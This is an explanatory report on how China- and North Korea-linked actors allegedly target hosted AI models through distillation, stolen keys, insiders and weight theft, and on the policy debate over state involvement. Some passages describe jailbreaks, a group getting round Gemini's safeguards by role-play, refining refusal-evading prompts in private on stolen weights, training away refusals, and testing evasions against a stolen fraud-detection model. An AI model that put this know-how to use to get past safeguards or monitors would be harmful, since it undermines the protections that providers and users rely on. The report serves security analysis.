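# State-linked targeting of cloud-hosted generative AI models by China and North Korea

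## What a hosted AI model consists of and how outsiders can get at it

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, code, images or other material in reply to a request. Most of the strongest American models are hosted, meaning that they run in data centres and customers use them over a network without receiving a copy. Open-weight models, by contrast, can be downloaded by anyone. US agencies, AI developers and security firms accuse actors linked to China and North Korea of trying to get hold of hosted models. The alleged methods include training rival models on the hosted models' answers, breaking into companies, stealing accounts and taking jobs under false names. The Chinese embassy in Washington has rejected the accusation about training on answers, calling it an attack on China's AI industry, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

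These accusations concern quite different things. "The model" is really a collection of files, texts, keys and machines, and several organisations hold them.

### One request, there and back

When an employee asks an AI assistant about the company's contracts, the company's software adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the company wrote and the employee normally never sees) and passages from connected documents, in this case the contracts. It then sends all of this to the provider's API, the interface through which software reaches a hosted model, along with a credential. The credential is usually a key, a long string of characters that proves a right of access. The provider's servers will accept the key from anyone who has it and charge the account's owner for the use.

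Once the key is accepted, the text goes to machines with specialised processors, mostly GPUs, whose memory holds the weights. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone with the weights file and suitable computers can run the model. Some customers train the base model further on their own data to produce a fine-tuned model. This is stored either as a second full set of weights or as an adapter, a smaller file that the software applies on top of the base weights. The processors compute an answer, the API returns it, and the provider, the customer or both may log the exchange.

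Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that serving software loads a model's weights into GPU memory once, at startup, and leaves them there in readable form for as long as the service runs. Training happens in a few tightly managed clusters, but serving puts copies of the finished model on many machines, often in other companies' buildings, so a model becomes more exposed once it goes on sale. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to shut the machine's owner out of the running model, reduces that exposure, but Jain and colleagues write that most serving does not use it. They are proposing their own defence, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but the loading procedure they describe is standard.

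### Who holds which part

A developer that sells access through its own API holds the base weights, its customers' fine-tuned versions and its own logs. According to Jain and colleagues, the developer usually controls the software while a cloud company owns the servers and the wiring between them.

Large cloud companies also sell other developers' models directly. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, AWS copies the developer's software for running and training the model into accounts that AWS owns, one per developer in each region. The developer cannot enter those accounts or see the logs or the customers' prompts and answers. This protects customers' privacy, but it also makes suspicious use harder for a developer to spot on Bedrock than on its own API. AWS does some of the monitoring instead. Under AWS's *Data retention*,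 customers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 must let AWS keep their prompts and answers for up to 30 days and possibly review them, without passing them to Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 has no such condition. AWS says that when a customer fine-tunes a model on Bedrock, the training data stays in the customer's account and the finished model goes into the account that AWS runs.

A customer can also run a model on processors it rents in its own cloud account. The model may be open-weight or licensed from a developer. For example, Poolside, which makes AI coding tools, now offers deployments that serve models from the customer's own GPUs. The safety of the weights then depends largely on how well the customer's administrators have set up the account.

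| Part | Served by its developer | Sold through a cloud company (Bedrock) | Run in the customer's own cloud account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Developer, often on rented machines | Cloud company, in accounts closed to the developer | Customer |
| Fine-tuned weights or adapters | Developer | Cloud company | Customer |
| System prompt and connected documents | Customer; the text of each request also reaches the developer | Customer; the text of each request also reaches the cloud company | Customer |
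| Logs | Developer, and the customer if it keeps its own | Customer, and the cloud company for some models | Customer |
| Keys and passwords in daily use | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Processors | Developer or its cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company, on hire to the customer |

Customers hold the keys in every column. Under AWS's terms, AWS protects the infrastructure, and customers are responsible for their own content and security settings.

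### Four kinds of taking

Copying the weights is the most complete form of theft, because the thief can then run the model, fine-tune it or sell access to it, at what Jain and colleagues call negligible marginal cost. The victim can close the breach and change every password but cannot switch off the copy. RAND, an American research organisation, grades defences against this theft from SL1 to SL5, according to how capable an attacker they can stop. Thefts of this kind have happened, at least to smaller targets. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, a Japanese summary of Google's September 2026 threat report, describes intruders who took proprietary AI models and drug research from a healthcare organisation and demanded a ransom. The summary does not mention any government involvement.

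Outsiders can also copy a model's behavior without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a company trains its own model on another model's answers. This is an ordinary research technique, but it causes disputes when the provider has forbidden it. It is the subject of NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The company ends up with the collected answers and a new model that imitates the original in the areas its questions covered. The provider can close the accounts involved but cannot take back answers already collected. The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers.

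A thief with a stolen key can use the service or its computers only until somebody cancels the key, and the owner gets the bill. Security firms call this LLMjacking. The market for such keys is large. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google found one server managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. Some intruders run a different model on the victim's computers. Gizmodo reports that a group Google tracks as UNC6508 ran an open-weight model inside its victims' cloud accounts to use their processors without leaving the trail that a commercial model would. Revoking stolen credentials works well against such misuse, but it doesn't refund the bill or retrieve any documents or logs that the same credentials opened.

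The remaining route is a foothold through people, suppliers or developer tools. A foothold is of little use by itself, but it can lead to any of the other three routes. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed to have compromised several widely used software projects, including LiteLLM, which companies use to connect their programs to many AI providers at once. According to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), the group planted a program that collected cloud keys from the machines victims used to build software, then made money from the keys through ransomware and extortion partners. Access can also come through staff. US prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for taking AI trade secrets to two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using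 Gemini to augment attacks* describes North Korean operatives who joined companies' IT departments under false identities. An employer who discovers an impostor can dismiss them and cancel their access within an hour or so, but cannot undo the theft of anything already copied.

Google's reports suggest that attackers have mostly avoided attacking the strongest models directly. *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026), which Google published in February, recorded no direct attacks on frontier models by the persistent, usually state-backed groups Google tracks, but it did record frequent extraction attempts by private companies around the world. In its May report, Google judged the models themselves highly resilient but the connecting software around them vulnerable. Google sells both AI models and security services and can only report what it detected,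 so these reports are weak evidence that nobody got in, though they are better evidence of where defenders keep finding intruders.

### Using AI is different from targeting it

Google divided its May report into "AI as a Tool" and "AI as a Target". Every Chinese and North Korean group it named appears under "AI as a Tool". APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. UNC2814, a Chinese group, told Google's Gemini model to act as a security expert to get its help finding security flaws in routers. These groups misused a service, and UNC2814 also tried to get around a model's safeguards, but neither obtained any part of a model. Reports of Chinese hackers using Gemini are therefore not evidence that China has stolen it.

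Reports that hacking is becoming more automated likewise add no known cases of model theft, though they matter a great deal to defenders. In September, according to Help Net Security, Google had not yet seen attackers run fully autonomous operations against real targets. By November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described a shift to autonomous attacks.

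Some cases combine using AI as a tool with targeting it. Premium models cost money and providers ban abusive accounts, so a group that wants AI as a tool may start using it without authorisation. Google observed UNC5673, another China-linked cluster, using relay software that pools many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single access point. This is unauthorised use of a service if the accounts are stolen or break the provider's terms, but it isn't theft of a model. UNC6508 also fits both categories. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that it borrows processors and searches for AI research in North American academic, medical and military institutions.

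### Where group names come from

Attribution is the judgement of who is behind an operation. Analysts at a security firm record the victims, malware, internet domains and addresses from an intrusion, link the ones that seem to belong together, and give the resulting cluster a provisional label. Google uses UNC, for "uncategorized", followed by a number, and Microsoft uses Storm followed by four digits. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, moves from activity clusters to temporary groups to named actors, and scores each piece of evidence for reliability and credibility. A permanent name reflects more work than a number does, though a numbered cluster may be just as real.

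The permanent names usually indicate a country. For China, CrowdStrike uses PANDA and Microsoft uses Typhoon. Since July 2026, Google has used CASTLE for China and NEPTUNE for North Korea. CrowdStrike therefore calls the group long known as APT41 Wicked Panda, Microsoft calls it Brass Typhoon, and Google renamed it SPIRE CASTLE in its *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026).

Different firms' names for hacking groups don't match exactly, because each firm sees different customers' networks and keeps most of that data private, so two firms may draw the boundary of "the same" group in different places. *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador, 2025) gathered 3,287 group names and used published lists of aliases to merge them into 977 clusters. Most clusters contained a single name. The largest contained 520, all supposedly tied to China's army, but the paper warns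 that errors in the alias lists inflate the biggest clusters. Some of the confusion comes from shared tools. Analysts once credited all use of a program called Winnti to one "Winnti Group", then discovered that several groups were using it. For North Korea, one name often covers several groups. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking groups and their methods, notes that some researchers put all of the country's state hacking under the name Lazarus.

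Methods alone seldom identify the group behind an attack. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) found that only 34% of the groups in ATT&CK had even one technique that no other listed group used. For software, the figure was 73% in ATT&CK but only 24% in Malpedia, a catalogue with five times as many groups. Pooling both catalogues and adding details from the underlying reports still left 64% of groups with no behaviour unique to them. Thin reporting on obscure groups explains part of this, but a resemblance to a known group's methods is still weak evidence on its own.

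Firms also state how confident they are in an attribution. Google grades the link between an incident and a group as confirmed, suspected (high or moderate confidence) or a possible association (low confidence), according to its *Suspected Attribution*. Whether the group works for a government is a separate judgement, and readers easily mistake confidence in one for confidence in the other.

### How close to the state

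"State-linked" is the broadest term. It means that someone has connected the activity to a government, its contractors or a group that serves it. The narrower terms mean different things and require different evidence.

An operation is state-directed if officials ordered it. Outsiders rarely see orders, so state direction is easiest to establish when the hackers are themselves a government unit, as with APT1, which MITRE lists as attributed to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. A group is state-sponsored if a government pays, employs or otherwise supports it, regardless of who chose a particular target. Researchers assess APT41 as a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group that also hacks for money, so an APT41 intrusion at an AI company could be either ordered by the state or done for the group's own profit.

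"Based in the country" describes only location. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) mentions Chinese undergraduates who ran an operation producing tools to exploit software flaws, but their nationality does not make it a government project. Reporters can blur this distinction unintentionally. Gizmodo quotes Google's wording that UNC6508's targeting is "aligned with the strategic interests" of China, while Infosecurity Magazine, covering the same report, refers to a Chinese nation-state actor. "Aligned" describes who would benefit, and many people in China could profit from American AI research without the government having asked for it.

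State awareness of a campaign implies a closer government link than a company's location does, but it falls short of sponsorship. In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that six Chinese companies had distilled American models "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies did not allege that officials ordered the campaigns, paid for them or received the results.

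## The view that China is taking American AI capability by design

In September, NSA, CISA and the FBI said only that state awareness was "likely". Others in Washington had already gone further. They believe Chinese AI companies, hackers and returning engineers are taking part in a national effort to obtain AI that China can't yet build itself.

Mahmood gives the fullest version of this view in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Mahmood describes a unified campaign that Chinese developers run with help from the Communist Party's security apparatus. Congressional investigators reached a similar view in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). They called the conduct "systematic, state-adjacent, and strategically directed", according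 to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign' to Distill AI*. The White House science office and the security firm CrowdStrike each make a narrower case.

### Why China would copy

The argument starts from China's goals. Mahmood, citing the US Director of National Intelligence's office, writes that China aims to dominate AI by 2030. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) adds that Beijing wants "control of the full AI stack", partly to strengthen its military. Mahmood also writes that the government subsidises AI by paying up to half the power costs of large AI data centres and giving businesses vouchers for computing time.

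This part of the case is well documented, although specialists disagree about what Beijing wants AI for. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, told the committee that China is working on everything from chips to applications, but that its policymakers want to put AI to use rather than pursue artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that can do most human mental work). If Chan is right, Beijing has less reason to take risks to obtain the strongest American model, though cheap copies of good models would still be very useful to it.

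US export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips. Mahmood cites an estimate that all Chinese organisations together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google, and dozens of developers and universities share it. But the Select Committee found that China still buys large volumes of advanced chips lawfully and smuggles restricted ones. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think-tank policy memo, mentions reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Nvidia's most advanced chips.

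A developer short of chips has an obvious reason to copy. Mahmood puts the cost of a single large training run at up to $400 million in 2024, and more since, while distillation mainly requires accounts and many questions. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, quotes Anthropic's complaint that competitors gain powerful capabilities through distillation in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, says China is trying to steal AI models "because it is behind us in the race for AI".

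But copying only partly replaces chips, because a company that has collected millions of answers must still train a model on them and run it. IAPS points out that advanced chips let distillers do this on a larger scale. Tighter chip controls therefore give Chinese companies more reason to distil but make it harder for them to use what they collect.

Since early 2025, the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones (about seven months as of April 2026). Mahmood also cites this pattern, which he thinks is better explained by Chinese labs repeatedly distilling new American models and releasing imitations than by independent research. That's a reasonable guess, but a steady lag could have other causes. Chinese researchers read the same published papers as everyone else, and it is easier to build something once a rival has shown that it works. According to Just Security's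 *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions, the public record doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese lab.

The best evidence of state direction comes from aviation, not AI. Mahmood recounts that from about 2013 to 2018, Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, recruited insiders at aviation companies and coordinated hacking attempts to obtain engine designs and other secrets. A US jury convicted Xu in 2021.

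CrowdStrike (2026) sees the same pattern in AI. Adam Meyers, who heads its work on hacking groups, says China "runs cyberespionage as industrial policy" to close the innovation gap. In its announcement, CrowdStrike names five China-linked groups that target technology companies but identifies no stolen model. It also sells protection against such groups.

Mahmood and the others conclude that AI developers are natural targets. The same reasoning applies to the cloud companies that store their model weights. Security teams should plan on this basis, but the conclusion is an inference from motive and past behaviour. Mahmood writes that espionage campaigns against the AI industry are "no doubt underway" and cites one that investigators have uncovered, the case of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer indicted in 2024.

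### What Linwei Ding took

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the supercomputing data centres that train and run its AI models. Prosecutors said he copied 1,255 internal documents, about 14,000 pages, to a personal cloud account from spring 2022 to spring 2023, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the confidential material containing trade secrets at more than 2,000 pages.

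Those secrets covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The department's list doesn't include model weights. The documents could help an engineer build a data centre for training and running large models, but nobody could use them to run Google's Gemini.

While copying the files, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. He then founded his own start-up, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, promising to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. That December, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

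It is much less clear whether anyone else received the files Ding took from Google. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury "he never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". The Justice Department's summary of the trial evidence describes pitches, plans and an application, but no handover.

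In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions and let the theft convictions stand, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reports. Ding has appealed his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage convictions, according to KSAT's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

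Before the August ruling, Chhabria had decided that an economic espionage charge doesn't require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors needed to show only that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes a stricter test when it explains the ruling by saying that prosecutors never proved Ding was working for China.

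The prosecutors failed on timing. The copying they charged as theft was over by spring 2023, but their evidence that Ding meant to work with state bodies came from that September and October. Judge Chhabria said it was "very hard" to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did months later. When the prosecutors pointed to the December download, Chhabria replied that they had never presented it to the jury as a theft. Arguing the case differently might have changed the result, and the appeal still may. So far, the courts have established a large theft by an insider who later sought Chinese government support, but not that any official asked for the files or received them.

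In April, before the ruling, Mahmood wrote that Ding collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers. The Justice Department doesn't mention intelligence officers in its summary. It says instead that Ding intended to help two government-controlled entities with a supercomputer and custom chips.

The US government is still pursuing companies connected to Ding. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it, saying that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

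### The White House memo of 23 April 2026

The Ding case concerns one employee and one company's data centres. In April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a much broader accusation. He wrote in memorandum NSTM-4 that the government has information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil leading American models, run by foreign entities "principally based in China". He said these entities use tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, and use jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) to expose proprietary information.

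Kratsios objects only to distillation without permission, which he says lets foreign companies sell products that seem to match American models on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. He adds that the copiers can remove safety protections. In a separate post, quoted in *White House Says China-Linked Actors Tried to 'Steal American AI'* (Ticong, 2026), he called such models "fragile foundations" to build on. If he is right about that, distillation captures less than the original's full value, though a weaker copy can still take customers away.

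The White House alleges that answers were collected through accounts. As Ticong notes, it didn't describe a dramatic breach, so its memo isn't evidence that China has stolen a model's weights.

The public evidence for this view came mostly from the companies that say they are victims. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already described large extraction campaigns, and Just Security's article describes the debate up to then as based on corporate disclosures. The companies can see logs that outsiders can't, but they compete with the firms they accuse. Kratsios had access to intelligence that the companies lack, and US sanctions decisions often rest on classified records, so the government may well know more than it has published, but readers outside the government can't verify that.

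Kratsios committed the administration to sharing information about the campaigns with American AI companies, helping them coordinate, and working with them on better defences. He also promised to "explore" ways of holding foreign actors accountable. The Next Web described the memo as a policy statement without binding rules or sanctions. IAPS objected that the memo leaves out chip controls, names no specific penalties and has no plan for enforcement. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Beijing called the accusations groundless.

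### From Chinese companies to a Chinese plan

Kratsios accused entities based in China, but in ASIS International's headline, the US government accuses "China". The argument's weakest step is treating an accusation against those entities as an accusation against China.

To show a single state design, investigators would need evidence that officials chose the targets, assigned the work or coordinated the companies with the hackers. According to ASIS International, the Select Committee's report instead describes a market in unauthorised access to American models, whose major customers include Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Peking University and Tsinghua University. The last two are public universities, which gives some support to the label "state-adjacent", but a university laboratory can buy cheap access to Claude for the same reason a start-up does. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax compete with one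 another, and each would gain from distillation even if Beijing had no AI policy.

Some who are pressing for action treat state involvement as an open question. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43–0 in April for the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies responsible and document any material help from their governments. Mahmood asks for a National Intelligence Estimate (a formal joint judgement by US intelligence agencies) that would cover "the extent of state support".

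Mahmood warns that if Beijing nationalised its AI industry, researchers could tell the intelligence services what to collect, and state hackers could coordinate with a national AI programme. This warning also fits badly with the claim of a unified campaign, because these would be important new powers only if such coordination is weak or missing today.

People who hold the view can reply that Beijing doesn't need to give orders. Mahmood points out that Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and the authorities have reportedly taken DeepSeek researchers' passports. Just Security's article adds that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" can carry copied capabilities into military and intelligence systems, whoever copied them. On this account, the government sets the goal, subsidises the industry, leaves companies to find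 the means and takes what it needs afterwards. Supporters of the view can also argue that the lack of published orders is weak evidence against it.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the copying is purely private. But saying that the state encourages and tolerates copying is a weaker claim than saying that the state planned it. A legal power to demand help isn't evidence that officials used it in a particular case, and prosecutors could not satisfy the judge even that Ding intended to benefit the state.

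Whether Chinese officials are directing the labs affects what Washington should do. Just Security's article recommends sanctions that would make distillation do Chinese labs more harm than good, and that could be withheld if the labs stopped. This approach makes most sense if the labs are choosing for themselves. If officials are directing them, a lab may not be free to stop, and the sanctions would have to put pressure on Beijing. Defenders would also face a harder problem, because a state could combine distillation with hacking and recruited insiders, as Xu combined hacking and recruitment in aviation.

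## The view that theft of model weights is the main danger

Distilled models typically fall well short of the original, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Someone who copies the weights gets the original itself. Some security researchers therefore consider weight theft the main danger, whichever government is behind it.

The main source of this view is *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). Sella Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 people for the report, including government specialists and security staff at leading AI companies.

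### Everything in one file

Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, a huge collection of data and methods that researchers spent years working out. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Training produces the weights. A rival who wants to reproduce them has to pay for the same things again, but a thief who has them needs only processors to run the model and a description of its architecture, meaning how its parts fit together before training. RAND thinks a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

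The owner can't take back stolen weights. RAND says at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time have leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Nobody has shown that a state was involved in either leak.

The provider also loses control over how people use the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, says that a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users and withdraw the model. Anyone who has the weights can also often easily reverse the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Theft has the same effects, but fewer people might end up with the model than after an open release, because a government with a stolen model has good reasons to keep it to itself.

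*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent support. Its researchers asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what the field should work on. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets ranked first for importance, confidential computing fourth, and tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights eighth.

This is weaker confirmation than it looks, partly because "AI assets" covers more than weights. The paper also discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI labs. Two of those three, Nevo and Dan Lahav, also wrote the RAND report, so the two publications aren't independent.

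RAND also concentrated on weights because they are easier to guard than the alternatives. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, but not several terabytes of weights. So RAND's focus doesn't by itself show that weights are an AI company's most valuable asset.

### What a thief could do that a customer can't

Google knows how the Chinese group UNC2814 instructed Gemini because Gemini runs on Google's computers. If the group had its own copy, Google would not see its instructions. Hackers could then use the model to plan an operation without revealing their targets, and nobody could ban them.

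A thief could also query the model as often as their processors allowed. A company that wanted to distil the model could generate training data for months without the risk of a provider closing its accounts. Providers usually hide the probability the model gives to each possible next word, but the company could record these probabilities, which are more informative for training a new model than the finished answer.

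Stolen weights would also help someone attack the provider's live model. A thief can calculate which changes to a prompt make the model more likely to give an answer it is trained to refuse, and can test them in private, whereas a customer has to guess at prompts and risks a ban with each attempt. Because the stolen copy and the live model have the same weights, a trick that works on one will probably work on the other until the provider retrains its model. The thief would still have to get past the filters that providers run separately from the model.

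### Models that developers hold back

Some models aren't on general sale. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the company's most capable model for cybersecurity and life sciences, which only vetted organisations can use. An earlier version, Mythos 5, was under US export controls for a time. A foreign intelligence service can't use such a model by opening an ordinary account, so it would have to pass the vetting under a false identity, take over a vetted organisation's access or steal the weights.

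But holding a model back may protect its abilities only for a while. Anthropic at first let only a handful of organisations use a Mythos-class model because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

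Those safeguards restrict customers but would do much less to stop someone who had the weights, because that person could leave out any separate filters and try to train away the refusals. A model for the general public also has to run on many more machines than one for a few dozen organisations. So a public release with good safeguards can make misuse through the API harder while giving thieves more machines from which to steal the weights.

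### Why steal a fine-tuned model?

A fine-tuned model is often weaker overall than the best public models, so its value to a thief lies in what its owner added through fine-tuning.

Models memorise some of their training text, especially passages that are repeated often. If a hospital or law firm has trained a model on its own files, a thief can keep prompting the stolen copy until it reproduces some of that text. The model may also reveal how the organisation works, such as which claims an insurer tends to doubt or which layouts a chip designer's engineers prefer.

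The most useful target for a hacking group might be a model that does security work. Suppose a bank has trained a model to detect fraud or suspicious logins. A group that stole a copy could test its methods on it until the copy no longer flagged them, and the bank would see none of the failed attempts.

Fine-tuned models can also be easier to steal. RAND assumes that defenders have a good chance of noticing someone copying a frontier model because it is so large, but a fine-tuning adapter may be no bigger than a few film files. A thief can't run the adapter without the base model's weights, though they can download those if the base model is open-weight.

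All this is inferred from how the models work. There is little public evidence of how often it happens. Extortionists did steal proprietary AI models from the healthcare organisation in Google's September report, but there is no sign of government involvement.

### How long a stolen model stays ahead

The main objection to this view is that models become outdated quickly. If anyone can download a model that is nearly as good, a government would risk a serious diplomatic incident by stealing one, for only a few months' advantage.

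Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that advantage by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI, came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, by which time the gap had grown to 93 days.

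Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are private. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even unintentionally, so the longer figure may better reflect performance on real work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, also guessed that an earlier Kimi model was about six months behind and probably did better on benchmarks than in practice.

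In cybersecurity the lag also seems to be longer than three months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, in July. On short tests of particular skills, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier, though AISI treats that comparison as weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model in cyber at its release but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

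A thief who copied a closed model on the day it was released would gain this entire lag as a lead. But breaking in and getting the model to run both take time, so the last column of the table assumes that the thief has a working copy two months after release.

| Source | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models | Lead left after two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December | 2 to 3 months | 0 to 1 month |
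| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | 4 months | 2 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | 6 to 8 months |
| AISI | Cyber, July | 4 to 7 months | 2 to 5 months |
| Barry | Cyber, October | 6 to 7 months | 4 to 5 months |

Stealing a model that is already on sale gives a spy agency very little advantage for general work. If the agency needed a few weeks to extract the weights and a few more to set up the model, Moonshot might by then have released an equally good one for free.

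Stealing a model before its public release would give the thief a longer lead over open-weight models. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Mythos gives a rough idea of the difference. The first model in that class, Mythos Preview, appeared in April with restricted access. The public version, Fable 5, followed on 9 June, and Raschka's figures imply that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook it by 4 November. If Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview, someone who stole the restricted model in April could have stayed ahead of every open-weight model for up to seven months, compared with at most five for someone who stole the public version.

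The lag may be shrinking, too. AISI's estimate of four to seven months is down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described its report as partly advocacy. AISI warns that its own result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

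### Chips and know-how

Critics also point out that a stolen model is useless without computers to run it. Kimi K3, an open-weight model whose requirements are public, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. One serving guide specifies at least eight Nvidia GB300 processors, and Mozilla's configuration lists 64 or more accelerators. Mowshowitz puts Kimi K3 near the bottom of the possible size range for Mythos, so a stolen Mythos could well need more.

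This matters much more to a Chinese company that wants to serve millions of customers than to a team of a few dozen hackers. AISI had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and a full run cost about $85 at Anthropic's list prices. A thief's costs would be different, but they wouldn't be prohibitive for a government.

The argument about know-how is harder to answer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), says that stolen weights are useful at once but remain a single model, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief later builds. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who obtained the technique before it was published would not have gained a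 model to run, but could have made all its later models much more useful.

Methods like this account for much of AI's progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Such methods are also harder to protect than model weights, because people can reveal them in conversation.

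A stolen training method is useful only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. China has developers who could use one within weeks, while North Korea would probably gain more from a finished model. Linwei Ding wanted to build supercomputers, which may be why he took designs rather than a model.

Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them. But for a Chinese lab that is only a few months behind, the know-how is probably more valuable than the weights.

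### Why a few months might be enough

People who put weight theft first can accept most of this and still reply that some abilities do their damage quickly.

In cybersecurity, AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can download anything comparable. Theft would take that time away, because the attacker would have the same model as the defenders, possibly without its safeguards. The effects would also outlast the lead. Hackers who used a stolen model to get into a power company's network in the first month might still be there a year later, when the model was obsolete.

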